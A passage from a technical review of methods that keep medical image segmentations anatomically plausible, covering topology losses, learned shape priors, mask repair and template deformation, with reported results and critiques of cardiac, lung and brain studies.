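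Ordinary methods of finding a centreline provide no gradient for training. Shit and colleagues replaced them with a soft version that works on probabilities, repeatedly taking the smallest and then the largest value in each pixel's neighbourhood. The number of repetitions must be at least the radius of the thickest vessel. They combined the resulting centreline loss with ordinary Dice loss, giving the centreline term at most half the total weight.

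They also proved that a perfect centreline score on both the structure and its background guarantees that the two masks have the same pieces and holes, provided that both reduce to centrelines and contain no knots. A nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee this. In the muscle ring with the one-pixel gap, the model misses one of about 138 centreline pixels, so the centreline Dice is about 0.996, the same as the ordinary Dice. Centreline Dice is good at catching thin branches that ordinary Dice overlooks, but it's no more sensitive to a narrow gap in a thick ring.

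A later variant, Skeleton Recall, uses only the expert's centreline and measures how much of it the prediction covers. The program can compute that centreline once, before training, which saves memory.

### A cheaper count

The Euler characteristic combines the Betti numbers into a single number. In two dimensions it is the number of pieces minus the number of holes, so a complete ring has a value of 0 and a broken one has a value of 1. A program can compute it quickly from windows of two by two pixels. It counts the windows with exactly one structure pixel, subtracts those with three, subtracts twice those with two on a diagonal, and divides the result by four. An isolated pixel is the only structure pixel in four windows, which gives 4/4 = 1. A three-by-three square with its centre missing has four windows with one structure pixel, at its outer corners, and four with three, around the hole,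 which gives (4 − 4)/4 = 0.

In *Topology Optimization in Medical Image Segmentation with Fast χ Euler Characteristic*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported that their method took 0.0134 seconds per item in training, 72.7 times faster than a persistent-homology loss, which took 0.9748 seconds. The advantage over centreline Dice, which took 0.0168 seconds, was much smaller.

Li and colleagues use the Euler characteristic to find regions where a first network's mask has the wrong topology, rather than adding it to the loss. They replace those regions with noise and train a second network to fill them in. They object to rule penalties in general because topological errors tend to occur where the image itself is blurred or faulty, so penalizing the network there would be futile. That seems too strong, given the improvements that others report on hearts, but a penalty indeed can't add detail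 that the scan lacks. At most, it can make the network's guess follow the rule.

The Euler characteristic can also miss errors, because a stray piece and an extra hole cancel out. Computing it patch by patch, as Li and colleagues do, makes this less likely. Much of their improvement came from the second network, not the Euler characteristic. On images of nerve cells, the average Betti error was 10.8 without either, 5.2 when the second network trained on regions chosen by plain pixel errors, and 4.9 when the regions were chosen using the Euler characteristic.

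### Do these losses teach topology? A test on brick walls

A loss can reduce topological errors without teaching the network anything about topology. If it helps the network cope with too few scans or careless labels, all the network's errors may become rarer, including gaps. *TopoMortar* (Valverde, Koga and colleagues, 2025) showed that this affects comparisons between losses. On a popular collection of retinal scans with only 13 training images, six alternative losses produced significantly fewer errors in the number of separate pieces than the usual combination of cross-entropy and Dice. On a similar collection with 538 training images, only three did.

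They therefore built a dataset of 420 photographs of brick walls, without such difficulties. The task is to outline the mortar, which forms a connected net with a hole for each brick. The dataset has 50 carefully labelled training images, and researchers can reintroduce the difficulties one at a time by using only ten images, or by using automatic or deliberately sloppy labels. Of the 350 test images, 50 show plain red walls like those in training. The other 300 have shadows, graffiti, unfamiliar colours, odd angles or objects in the way.

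The team trained the same network ten times with each of eight losses. With plenty of accurate labels, only centreline Dice and Skeleton Recall significantly beat the ordinary loss on both familiar and unfamiliar walls. Centreline Dice significantly improved every count. On unfamiliar walls, it cut the average error in the number of pieces from 197 to 81 and in the number of holes from 88 to 52. Skeleton Recall was less consistent, significantly improving the hole count on familiar walls and the piece count on unfamiliar ones, where its hole count was slightly worse than the ordinary loss's. Some other losses beat the ordinary one on unfamiliar walls only.

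Randomly changing the colours of the training images helped about as much as changing the loss. With varied colours, the ordinary loss had an error of 70 pieces and 53 holes on unfamiliar walls, better than most of the topology losses without colour changes. Combining centreline Dice with varied colours reduced the errors to 17 pieces and 15 holes.

Training times also differed greatly, from 2.3 hours with the ordinary loss to 152 hours with the slowest. Centreline Dice took 3.1 hours but needed almost three times as much memory as the ordinary loss, and a loss based on persistent homology took 50 hours.

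Mortar forms a thin net, the kind of structure centreline losses were designed for. Valverde and colleagues found that results on mortar closely tracked results on four other datasets, but those consist of vessels, cracks and cell boundaries, which are also thin. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the losses would perform on a ventricle or a thick ring of muscle. It also didn't include Betti matching or the penalty with fixed counts that Clough and colleagues used on hearts.

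### Penalising the worst neighbour

Some of the same researchers later found a way to reduce topological errors without measuring topology. In *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* (2026), Valverde, Papadopoulos and colleagues replace each pixel's score during training with the worst score among its neighbours that have the same true label, then apply the ordinary loss. In the muscle ring, the scores of the eight pixels in the gap also replace those of the pixels on either side, so they account for 24 terms of the loss instead of eight. The change takes three lines of code and hardly slows training.

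Across 13 datasets, including the brick walls, this method usually produced the fewest errors in the number of pieces. It worked for blood vessels and mostly for cells, but results on other medical structures were mixed. It halved the errors for cirrhotic livers but made results worse for the small brain lesions of multiple sclerosis, perhaps because it favours smooth, coherent shapes.

The study also gives reason to doubt that losses have a fixed ranking. On the larger retinal collection, centreline Dice had an average error of 37 pieces, against 11 for the ordinary loss. In the TopoMortar study, centreline Dice had been the best on the same collection, with 17 against 44. Valverde and colleagues note that centreline Dice is very sensitive to its settings. *ContextLoss*, which penalises whole broken stretches of a vessel, also did better than centreline Dice in its developers' tests, repairing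 up to 44% more gaps. Such gains are probably real on the data tested, but a developer working on another organ would have to test the losses again.

### Choosing the weight, and new patients

Every penalty needs a weight, and there is no formula for choosing it. In *ContextLoss*, raising the weight from 0.08 to 0.2 on retinal vessels cut the measure of unclosed gaps from 2.35 to 1.38 but lowered Dice from 0.822 to 0.806. The network had closed gaps partly by drawing all vessels thicker, which may be a good trade for tracing connections but is a bad one for measuring vessel width.

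The problem grows with the number of rules. El Jurdi and colleagues warn that one penalty may overshadow another. A developer who wrote a separate penalty for each of Painchaud and colleagues' 16 heart rules would have 16 weights to balance. Other ways of combining constraints make training more stable, such as barrier functions, which grow steeply as an output approaches a limit.

However heavily the penalty is weighted, the network can still break the rule on a new patient, because the penalty applies only during training. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this as an inherent limitation of topology losses. Their penalty more than halved the errors on ACDC's test hearts but didn't eliminate them. A developer who needs every mask to be valid has to constrain the network's output directly.

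A partial remedy is to keep using the penalty after training. The version by Clough and colleagues needs only the target counts, so a developer can apply it to a new scan and adjust the network until its output matches them. But the output may still match the counts with features in the wrong place. Betti matching can't correct this because it needs an expert's mask, which a new patient's scan doesn't have.

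## Learning the range of possible shapes from expert drawings

A penalty on gaps works only if somebody has thought to forbid gaps. Expert drawings, by contrast, show which shapes experts accept even if nobody has put the rules into words. A program can learn the range those shapes cover and treat anything far outside it as suspect, without needing examples of impossible hearts. But it also learns any accidental features the drawings share.

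### Mean, modes and coefficients

*Active Shape Models* (Cootes, Taylor and colleagues, 1995) describes the classic method, the statistical shape model. An expert marks the same landmarks on every training image, some at recognisable places such as corners and the rest spaced between them. The program then shifts, rotates and scales the outlines until they line up as well as possible, so that only differences in shape remain.

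Landmarks don't move independently. In a wide ventricle, for example, all the points along one side lie further out. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, finds these patterns of joint movement, or modes, and ranks them by how much of the variation they explain. Any outline is then approximately:

shape = mean shape + b₁ × mode 1 + b₂ × mode 2 + …

The mean and the modes are the same for everyone, while the coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on describe one patient. Cootes (2000) gives the usual limit in *An Introduction to Active Shape Models*, which is that each coefficient must stay within three standard deviations of zero, its average. If a coefficient has a variance of 4 across the training drawings, its standard deviation is 2, so it must stay between −6 and 6. Suppose this mode widens the ventricle, and each unit of the coefficient moves one landmark on the side wall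 outward by 0.5 mm. The mode can then move that landmark at most 3 mm from its average position. If a blurred edge in a new image would place the landmark 4.5 mm out, which needs a coefficient of 9, the program cuts the coefficient to 6.

A shape with every coefficient at its limit would pass this test but might not look like a real heart. Cootes and colleagues therefore also describe a limit on the combined distance from the mean. The program moves any shape beyond this limit back to the edge of the permitted region, which they named the "Allowable Shape Domain".

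Their heart model came from 66 outlines that a cardiologist had drawn over ultrasound images. Each outline had 96 landmarks, or 192 coordinates, which the model reduced to 12 coefficients. The first coefficient changed the width of the heart, and the second changed the wall between the ventricles. The limits on each came from the outlines, and nobody had asked the cardiologist to state them. To outline a new heart, the program starts with the average shape, moves each landmark towards the strongest edge nearby, brings the shape back within the limits, and repeats the last two steps. In one image, part of the boundary at the top of the ventricle was missing, and the program estimated its position from the visible parts.

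The method assumes that the permitted shapes form a simple rounded region around the mean. When the researchers tried it on worm-like shapes that bend, the landmarks followed curves, which straight-line modes can't reproduce. Some of the worms the model generated were badly distorted compared with those in the training set. *Mesh2SSM++* (2025) raises the same objection to linear models of anatomy. Linear models are still used, and *A Strong Linear Baseline for Whole-Heart Cardiac Shape Completion on CT* (2026) offers an open one that covers eleven structures of the heart.

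### From modes to a latent space

An autoencoder is a neural network that can represent such curved variation. Its encoder compresses a mask to a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the mask from that list. The network is trained to rebuild masks accurately, but the list is far too short to store every pixel, so the numbers come to represent the main ways hearts differ. The space of all such lists is called the latent space, and each point in it stands for one shape. The coefficients of a statistical shape model also form a space of this kind, but steadily changing one coefficient can only move a landmark in a straight line.

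Oktay, Ferrante and colleagues (2017), in *Anatomically Constrained Neural Networks (ACNN)*, were among the first to use this idea to train segmentation networks. They trained an autoencoder on expert heart masks, compressing each one to 64 numbers, and then used its encoder in the loss of a second network that labelled scans:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (distance between the codes of the predicted and expert masks)²

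A further term, unrelated to anatomy, keeps the network's internal numbers small. If the code had only two numbers, the expert mask might have the code (1.0, 0.5) and the predicted mask (1.4, 0.2). The squared distance would be 0.4² + 0.3², or 0.25. With the paper's weight of 0.01, this adds 0.0025 to the loss. The encoder is a differentiable network, so the penalty has a slope without persistent homology. The penalty also depends on the whole shape, whereas cross-entropy adds up separate pixels. The autoencoder is used only during training, so the method takes no extra time on a new scan.

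The researchers trained it on 900 MRI scans of healthy volunteers and tested it on 200 more. Without the penalty, the same network had a Dice of 0.773 for the heart muscle, or 0.785 when its training included simulated movement. With the penalty, Dice was 0.811. On ultrasound images of full hearts, the method cut the Hausdorff distance from 11.9 to 7.0 mm compared with a standard network, while Dice rose only from 0.906 to 0.912, because the penalty had removed stray regions and odd shapes that hardly affected overlap.

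The 64 numbers seem to describe anatomy. Varying one changed the thickness of the muscle, and varying another changed the side wall of the ventricle. A simple classifier used such codes to label the hearts of 60 ACDC patients as normal, dilated or thickened, and was right for 91.6% of them. It was right for 86.6% when it used 64 linear modes instead, a difference of only three patients.

But 64 numbers can't describe a heart precisely. When the researchers predicted the code from a scan and decoded it directly, they got only a rough outline, with a Dice of 0.734. This is a good reason to use the latent space as a penalty rather than as the source of the mask, but a penalty is only a soft constraint. It may also do little to prevent small faults. The researchers randomly changed a tenth of the labels while training the autoencoder, so that slightly different masks would get similar codes.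 A mask with a ten-pixel hole may therefore have almost the same code as one without it. That would help explain why Painchaud and colleagues, who tested a network of this kind, still found many invalid slices.

### Linked landmarks instead of pixels

Another approach is to output landmarks, as a statistical shape model does, instead of labelling pixels. *Improving anatomical plausibility in medical image segmentation via hybrid graph neural networks* (Gaggion, Mansilla and colleagues, 2022) introduces HybridGNet. Its encoder turns a chest X-ray into a latent code, and its decoder turns the code into the positions of 120 landmarks: 44 around the right lung, 50 around the left lung and 26 around the heart. A fixed table, the adjacency matrix, records which pairs of landmarks are linked, and the decoder uses these links to combine information from nearby landmarks.

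The network is a variational autoencoder, except that it takes in an image and produces an outline. Its encoder gives a centre and a spread for each number in the latent code, instead of a single value, and training pulls these towards the centre and spread of a standard bell curve. As a result, nearby codes tend to produce similar shapes, and a code drawn at random should produce a believable one.

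The links between landmarks are the same for every patient, so joining the landmarks and filling in each outline gives two lungs and a heart, with no stray islands or missing patches. The fixed links make this part of plausibility a hard constraint. The model learns the rest, so it can still put a landmark in the wrong place.

On a Japanese collection of 247 X-rays, HybridGNet had a Dice of 0.933 for the heart and a Hausdorff distance of 11.6 mm. A plain U-Net had a higher Dice, 0.942, but its Hausdorff distance was 25.2 mm. The nnU-Net, a version of U-Net that configures itself for each dataset and averages five networks, did better than both, with 0.952 and 9.8 mm. The advantage of landmarks was clearer when the researchers covered part of each X-ray with a black box. As they covered more of the image, both pixel-based networks deteriorated faster than HybridGNet.

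Much of HybridGNet's accuracy came from connections that bypass the latent code and carry local image detail to the landmarks. Without them, its Dice score for the heart was 0.913, slightly above the 0.906 of a version that used linear modes. The most accurate version is therefore also less constrained to the learned range of shapes.

Training HybridGNet requires landmarks that mark the same places in every patient, which few datasets have. Gaggion, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mask-HybridGNet* how to train such a model from ordinary masks. Their program traces the edge of the expert's mask and compares it with the predicted landmarks using the Chamfer distance, which is the average squared distance from each landmark to the nearest edge pixel plus the average squared distance from each edge pixel to the nearest landmark. This distance ignores the order of the landmarks,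 so extra penalties keep the links between them short, even and smooth.

The researchers also found that a landmark with a given number settled in roughly the same anatomical place in different patients, though they hadn't trained for this. They argue that the decoder couldn't generalise otherwise. If landmark 15 marked the tip of the heart in one patient and the side wall in another, nothing the decoder learned about it would apply to other patients.

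The method's overlap scores were usually a little lower than nnU-Net's. For the heart in the Japanese X-rays, its best version had a Dice of 0.941, against 0.953. The gap was larger for heart muscle in a set of 45 MRI scans, at 0.673 against 0.734. The model draws the muscle as the space between an inner and an outer outline, so a small error in either one affects a large share of a thin ring. The links also don't stop the inner outline from crossing the outer one, which would break the ring.

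The landmark model did much better than nnU-Net on ultrasound scans of fetal heads from three collections with different labelling. After training on all three, nnU-Net left some images blank and had a Dice score of 0.356 on one collection. The landmark model scored 0.951, partly because it can't leave an organ out. For the same reason, it would presumably outline an organ that a surgeon had removed. It also works only in two dimensions and can't represent branching vessels.

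### CNVAE: learning validity without the rules

*Evaluation of Anatomical Shape Priors in Deep Learning-Based Cardiac Multi-Compartment Segmentation* (Hudler, Thaler and Urschler, 2026) gives reason to doubt that shape priors add much to a good network. The researchers calculated the usual volumes, shapes and relative positions of seven heart structures from 20 CT scans, and penalised a 3D U-Net for departing from them. Without any penalty, the network's Dice score was 0.909. A penalty on volume or shape didn't change the score, and one on relative position lowered it to 0.890. The researchers concluded that the plain network had already learned much of the anatomy, and they recommended richer priors, such as generative models trained on masks. But they measured only overlap and distance, and an average volume contains no information about holes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better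 prior would produce fewer impossible hearts.

Jiang and colleagues tested this directly with CNVAE, a model adapted from a variational autoencoder built to generate realistic faces. Its latent space has seven layers, from a coarse grid of 4 by 4 positions to finer grids of 16 by 16, with 20 numbers at each position. The total is 23,360 numbers, compared with 64 in Oktay and colleagues' model, so CNVAE can describe both the overall shape of a heart and the details of its edges. Because the mask has only 16,384 pixels, the model restricts shapes through the probabilities it learns for these numbers, not through simple compression.

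In training, the model makes two estimates of the latent numbers, one from the scan and the expert's mask together and one from the scan alone. The decoder has to rebuild the expert's mask from the first estimate, while a penalty pulls the two estimates together:

training score = accuracy of the rebuilt mask − 3 × (gap between the two estimates, added up over the seven layers)

A further penalty keeps the estimate from the scan close to the model's prior, which is its distribution for hearts before it is given a scan. A new patient has no expert mask, so the model estimates the latent numbers from the scan alone and decodes them. This probably helps where the image is blurred, because one set of latent numbers describes the whole heart. Neighbouring pixels are therefore more likely to be labelled according to the same interpretation of a blurred patch than when a network labels each pixel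 separately.

The researchers trained it on the 100 ACDC training patients and tested it on the other 50. They checked every mask for nine errors adapted from Painchaud and colleagues' list: a hole in any of the three parts (three errors), any part split into more than one piece (three), a right ventricle detached from the muscle (one), and a left ventricle touching the background or the right ventricle (two).

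The anatomical validity rate is the share of masks with none of these errors. The list leaves out the earlier rules on dents and roundness, so a valid mask could still have an odd outline.

| Method | Dice | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard networks (average) | 0.908 | 73.6% |
| U-Net with a latent penalty | 0.915 | 85.3% |
| U-Net with a penalty in a layered latent space | 0.915 | 87.9% |
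| Diffusion model (MedSegDiff) | 0.882 | 13.8% |
| CNVAE | 0.906 | 99.2% |

CNVAE's pass rate was close to that of the experts' own masks, which was 99.7%. CNVAE was smaller than all four standard networks, and its Dice score was not significantly worse than theirs. Its training did not use the nine rules, whereas topology losses reward a network for what the test measures. The result is therefore good evidence that a program can learn unstated rules from valid examples alone.

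Generating masks doesn't ensure that they are valid. The diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, had about 150 times as many parameters as CNVAE, yet most of its masks were invalid. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why, and a single model trained on data from 100 patients is weak evidence against diffusion in general.

A second version of CNVAE edits masks made by other networks. The researchers trained it on pairs of masks, one from a standard network and one from the expert. It raised the four networks' average validity from 73.6% to 98.0% and left their Dice unchanged at 0.908. An earlier editor of the same general kind raised validity to 92.1% but lowered Dice to 0.882.

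They then tried the editor on masks from HighResNet, a network not used in its training. HighResNet's Dice of 0.903 was almost as high as the standard networks', but only 27.6% of its masks were valid, so comparing the networks by Dice would barely have revealed the difference in validity. Editing raised validity to 89.9% and lowered Dice to 0.890. The earlier editor reached 89.0% validity, so CNVAE lost most of its advantage on that measure with an unfamiliar network.

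The researchers acknowledge that the editor never receives the MRI, so its corrections may not match the patient. Neither version guarantees a valid mask, but a developer can get that guarantee by adding a step that moves each faulty mask to a nearby valid one.

### The range depends on who was drawn

Jiang and colleagues describe HighResNet's masks as "out-of-distribution", but only the network was new. The patients came from the same Dijon hospital as the training set, so the test doesn't show how CNVAE would handle a heart unlike any in ACDC.

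The method has had this problem from the start. Cootes points out that a model trained only on squares can't produce a rectangle. He suggests leaving out each training example in turn and checking whether a model built from the rest can reproduce it. A large error means the model needs more examples, but a small error shows only that the training set has another example like the one left out, not that it covers every kind of patient.

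Even a shape in the training set may fall outside the learned range, because developers usually keep only enough modes to explain most of the variation, perhaps 98%. Cootes and colleagues warned that if only one or two examples show a particular variation, the mode that describes it may be dropped. They advised choosing varied examples over many similar ones, and thought human expertise mattered in making that choice.

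HybridGNet was less accurate for types of patients who were rare or missing in the drawings it learned from. Its Japanese training set contained few young people, and its accuracy dropped sharply for patients aged 18 and under in two other collections. Gaggion and colleagues also used it to measure the width of the heart relative to the chest, a ratio that is normally no more than 0.5. After training on normal hearts only, it tended to underestimate the ratio, and for patients with ratios above 0.5, its results correlated with radiologists' measurements at 0.70. Adding 117 X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts to the training set raised this to 0.85. Some of the improvement probably came from the added X-rays having the same source as the test images, since the correlation for normal hearts also rose, from 0.80 to 0.88.

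The researchers also tested HybridGNet on tuberculosis patients with a collapsed lung, again after training it on normal anatomy. Radiologists had outlined each lung in two ways, once around the part that still held air and once where the lung would normally be. HybridGNet's outlines were much closer to the second kind, and the U-Net showed this tendency less strongly. The researchers suggest that the difference between the two networks' outlines could help measure the severity of the disease. But HybridGNet alone would give a doctor the wrong answer about how much of the lung still held air.

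More varied drawings help. The landmark model for fetal heads had a Dice score of 0.827 on one collection when trained on another, and 0.951 when trained on all three. But varied drawings can be hard to find. *A Strong Linear Baseline* used independent test sets of only 58 and 20 scans, and reports no known larger public collection with expert labels for all eleven structures.

The validity rate does not reveal this problem. If a model draws an enlarged heart too small, the drawing can still have no holes, no loose pieces and every part in its proper place.

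## Guaranteeing valid shapes by repair or by template

About one in 125 of CNVAE's masks still broke an anatomical rule. A developer who can't accept any failures needs a hard constraint on every output. The two main ways to impose one are to repair a network's faulty masks or to start with a correct shape and allow the program only to bend it.

### Repair with a denoising autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to restore a clean input from a damaged one. In *Post-DAE*, Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues (2020) trained one to rebuild expert masks that they had deliberately damaged. They added and removed random polygons, lines and ellipses, thickened or thinned the organs, and swapped labels near the edges. The autoencoder compressed each lung mask from about a million pixels to 512 numbers, which leaves little room to record a stray blob.

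Once trained, it can clean up masks from any other program. It doesn't use the scan, so it can learn from masks that experts drew on a different type of image. The gains were largest for poor masks. On chest X-rays, an older type of classifier that judged each pixel by the texture around it had a Dice score of 0.781 for the lungs. Repair raised this to 0.865 and cut the Hausdorff distance from 91 to 32. For a better classifier, which outlined both lungs and heart, repair cut the distance from 72 to 61 but lowered the Dice score slightly, from 0.956 to 0.951. But on heart MRI, repair raised a poor Dice score of 0.46 only to 0.47. If most of the ventricle is missing or misplaced, it is hard to tell from the mask alone where it should be.

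This method doesn't guarantee a valid mask, because the repaired mask is another network's prediction and no program checks it. It also pulls the masks of truly abnormal lungs towards normal shapes.

### Searching for the nearest valid heart

Painchaud and colleagues added the missing check, using their 16 rules for the short-axis view. The five rules on dents and roundness are matters of degree, so they need cut-offs. The roundness rule, for example, divides a shape's area by that of a circle with the same perimeter, which gives 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. The researchers set the cut-offs using the ACDC training masks, which include sick patients, so that no clinically relevant shape would fail. The experts who drew those masks had never put these limits into numbers. The rules aren't part of the loss, so they needn't be differentiable, and ordinary image processing can check them.

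The method first trains a variational autoencoder on expert masks, compressing each one to 32 numbers. The repair will later move along straight lines in this latent space, so the points between two valid hearts should also be valid. To encourage this, the researchers turned every heart to a standard position and trained the model to predict, from a weighted sum of the 32 numbers, where the slice lay between the heart's base and apex. They then decoded 25 points between each of 300 pairs of expert masks. Of these in-between hearts, 65% broke a rule with an ordinary autoencoder, 5.8% with a plain variational autoencoder, and 1.25% with a variational autoencoder that had both additions. Neither addition helped by itself.

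The expert masks are far too few to fill this space, since 32 numbers that can each be positive or negative have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of signs. The program therefore draws random points from the area where the experts' masks lie, decodes each one and keeps it only if the resulting heart meets all 16 rules. It stops when it has 4 million valid points.

To repair a faulty mask, the program encodes it as a point z and finds the nearest valid point, n. Decoding n would give a valid heart at once, but a smaller move may be enough. The program therefore looks along the line between them:

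new point = z + α × (n − z)

At α = 0 the point hasn't moved, and at α = 1 it has reached n. Suppose the code has only two numbers, with z at (1.0, 2.0) and n at (1.8, 1.4), exactly one unit away. Suppose also that every point from α = 0.4 onwards decodes to a valid heart. The program has to discover this by testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding half of it each time:

| Test | α | Valid heart? | Remaining range |
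|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | no | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | yes | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | yes | 0.375 to 0.40625 |

The search stops after five tests. The smallest value that passed is 0.40625, so the program decodes the point (1.325, 1.756). The point has moved about 0.41 units instead of one.

Halving works best if hearts become valid at one place on the line and stay valid from there. If there were also a short valid stretch around α = 0.1, the five tests would miss it and the repair would be larger than necessary. The result would still be valid, because the program has already checked it.

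### What each step adds

The researchers repaired the masks of the 11 methods whose faults they had counted. Each method had between 55 and 572 invalid slices out of 1,076 (the paper also gives the total as 1,078) before repair, and none afterwards. The results for the 2017 winner and for an entry with more faults show what each step contributed:

| Repair | Winner: invalid slices | Winner: Dice | Other entry: invalid slices | Other entry: Dice |
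|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 0.926 | 324 | 0.907 |
| One pass through the autoencoder | 21 | 0.923 | 42 | 0.903 |
| Nearest expert mask's code | 0 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.752 |
| Nearest of the 4 million points | 0 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.887 |
| Halving towards that point | 0 | 0.923 | 0 | 0.903 |

Replacing each faulty mask with the nearest expert's shape is an easy way to guarantee validity. Keeping the corrected mask close to the original is harder, and the method uses the 4 million points and the halving to do this. The full method takes about a second per image. A version retrained to turn faulty masks into valid ones directly is ten times faster but left seven of the winner's slices invalid.

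The average loss of accuracy from repair looks small, partly because most slices needed none. The worst entry had 572 invalid slices, more than half the total, and repair lowered its Dice from 0.800 to 0.752. Its Hausdorff distance improved from 27.5 to 10.2 mm, presumably because repair removed stray regions far from the heart. But the average error in the right ventricle's ejection fraction rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percentage points. Painchaud and colleagues write that their method doesn't worsen overall scores even for inaccurate entries, but that isn't true of this entry.

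### Two invalid ultrasound images

The researchers also tested the method on 2,000 ultrasound images showing a lengthwise view of the heart, using 12 rules adapted to that view. Seven segmentation methods had each produced between 10 and 101 invalid segmentations. After repair, six methods had none left, and the seventh, an older technique that doesn't use deep learning, had two.

The failure came from the step that turns each heart to a standard position. The program works out the rotation from the faulty mask, repairs the heart in the standard position and then turns it back. One original mask was so bad that the program misjudged the heart's orientation, and the repaired heart ended up on its side. One of the 12 rules compares the width of the ventricle with the thickness of its wall, both measured halfway along a box drawn around the heart. Those measurements are wrong for a heart lying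 sideways, so a shape that had passed in the standard position failed in the final one.

These two images contradict the paper's claim that the method produces plausible hearts "under any circumstances". The method guarantees that a heart obeys the listed rules when the program checks it, but a later step can make the heart break them. The program could check the final mask again and withhold it if it fails, in which case a person would have to draw one. This is acceptable for a hard constraint, which only requires that the program never output an invalid mask.

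### Valid but wrong

Even a guarantee without exceptions would cover only the listed rules. Painchaud and colleagues say that the repaired mask may be far from the expert's. If a faulty mask hardly overlaps the patient's heart, the program replaces it with the nearest valid shape, which may be no closer to that heart. They show repaired masks with smooth, closed ventricles in the wrong place. The repair can't correct this because, like Jiang and colleagues' mask editor, it doesn't use the scan.

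A repair can also hide a useful warning. A doctor who sees a ventricle in two pieces knows that the program has failed and will redraw it. After repair, the same failure may look like an ordinary heart. Painchaud and colleagues argue that doctors can't trust measurements from a program that sometimes draws impossible shapes, and that a plausible mask close to the expected one is better. Their argument is reasonable when the repair is small. A developer could keep the warning by recording how much each repair changed the mask and sending the most heavily changed masks to a person.

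### Bending a template

Using a template avoids some of these problems because the network works from the scan throughout. *TEDS-Net* (Wyburd, Dinsdale and colleagues, 2021) starts with a drawing of a plain ring, which has the same topology as heart muscle in a slice through the middle of the ventricle. For each point in the scan, the network predicts a position in this template and copies the label there. If the positions vary smoothly, the result is a bent and stretched ring.

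The ring keeps its topology if the deformation is continuous and one-to-one, and its inverse is also continuous. Such a deformation can stretch the ring but can't break it, because that would require a tear, or close its hole, because that would require different points to merge. If the deformation and its inverse are also smooth, the deformation is called a diffeomorphism.

The usual test for this is the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the deformation changes a tiny patch of the image. If it sends the point (x, y) to the position (X, Y) in the template, the determinant is:

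J = (∂X/∂x)(∂Y/∂y) − (∂X/∂y)(∂Y/∂x)

Here ∂X/∂x is the rate at which X changes as x increases, and the other terms are defined in the same way. A determinant of 2 means the patch doubles in area, and 0.5 means it halves. At 0 the patch collapses to a line or a point, and a negative value means it has turned over, as part of a sheet does when it folds. The determinant must therefore stay positive everywhere.

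A single row of points is enough to show a fold. Suppose the template has one band of muscle, between positions 2.3 and 3.2. Every point takes its label from the same position in the template, except point 1, which the network has shifted by 1.5:

| Point in the scan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the template | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Label | background | muscle | background | muscle | background |

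Point 1 has moved past point 2. In one dimension, the Jacobian determinant is the slope, which between these points is (2 − 2.5)/1, or −0.5. The band of muscle appears twice, although the template contains it only once.

### Keeping the sheet flat on a pixel grid

A common way to avoid folds is to build a large deformation from many tiny ones. TEDS-Net limits the first movement to half a pixel in each direction, so that neighbouring points can't overtake each other. It then applies the deformation to itself repeatedly, doubling the number of steps each time, so eight rounds give 256 small steps. In theory, if the first deformation is one-to-one, the final one is too.

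In practice, a computer stores the deformation only at grid points and estimates the values in between, which introduces errors that can grow with each round. Wyburd and colleagues therefore smooth the deformation between rounds, store the result on a finer grid and penalise abrupt changes during training. They tested TEDS-Net on 100 slices from ACDC. An ordinary U-Net gave the muscle the wrong number of pieces or holes in ten slices, a network adapted from a program for aligning brain scans did so in six, and TEDS-Net did so in none. TEDS-Net's Dice was slightly lower than the U-Net's (0.86 against 0.87), but its Hausdorff distance was about half as large.

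Without the safeguard that penalizes abrupt changes, 35 of the 100 slices had the wrong topology. Without the one that smooths between rounds, only three did, even though about two-thirds of the points in one of the network's two deformations had folded. The amount of folding is therefore a poor predictor of how many rings break, probably because a fold does no harm where the label is the same on both sides.

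Zero failures in 100 slices is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The "D" in TEDS-Net originally stood for "Diffeomorphic". In *Anatomically plausible segmentations* (2024), Wyburd, Dinsdale and colleagues changed it to "Deformation", because a field stored on a grid doesn't qualify as a diffeomorphism. The masks could also have the right topology and still be wrong. In some difficult slices, TEDS-Net drew the muscle too thick, which the researchers attributed to the smoothing.

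Other methods still produce occasional folds. *AtlasMorph* (2025), which learns brain templates for patients of different ages, found a few negative determinants and attributed them to numerical errors in the repeated doubling. *One Frame, Full Heartbeat* (2026), which generates a moving 3D heart from a single MRI frame, reported folds at 0.0005% of points on average and under 0.002% in every patient.

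### Proving that there is no fold

Such percentages usually come from a check at the grid points, which can miss folds between them. In the row of points above, this check estimates the slope at each point from its two neighbours, which gives (2 − 0)/2 = 1 at point 1, (3 − 2.5)/2 = 0.25 at point 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1 at point 3. All three are positive, so the check misses the fold. This happens because the estimate at point 1 doesn't use the position of point 1, the one that moved.

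*Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (Zhao, Zhou and Liao, 2026) gives a two-dimensional version of this example and a test that also covers the points between grid points. In 3D, the determinant follows a known formula within each cell of eight neighbouring grid points. The test calculates 27 numbers such that the determinant at any point in the cell is a weighted average of them. If all 27 are positive, the determinant is positive throughout the cell. The test also allows for rounding errors. If every cell passes and the edge of the image stays fixed, the deformation is one-to-one.

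Their program aligns one brain scan with another to carry an expert's labels from one patient to the next. It accepts a change to the deformation only if all 6.8 million cells pass. On 49 pairs of brains, its deformations had no folds and a mean Dice of 0.821 over 35 structures, 0.022 higher than ANTs, a widely used alignment program. The usual check found no folds in ANTs's deformations either, but the new test found some in all 49, with a median of ten folded cells per pair. Another program, TransMorph, had the highest Dice, 0.88, although its training data had included these patients. About 2% of its cells were folded, so folding apparently has almost no effect on overlap scores.

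A deformation without folds can still put the labels in the wrong place. On a third collection of brains, Zhao and colleagues' method had a Dice score of 0.687, against 0.726 for ANTs, even though every deformation passed the test for folds. Their method compares brightness directly, and it did worst on pairs of scans with different brightness.

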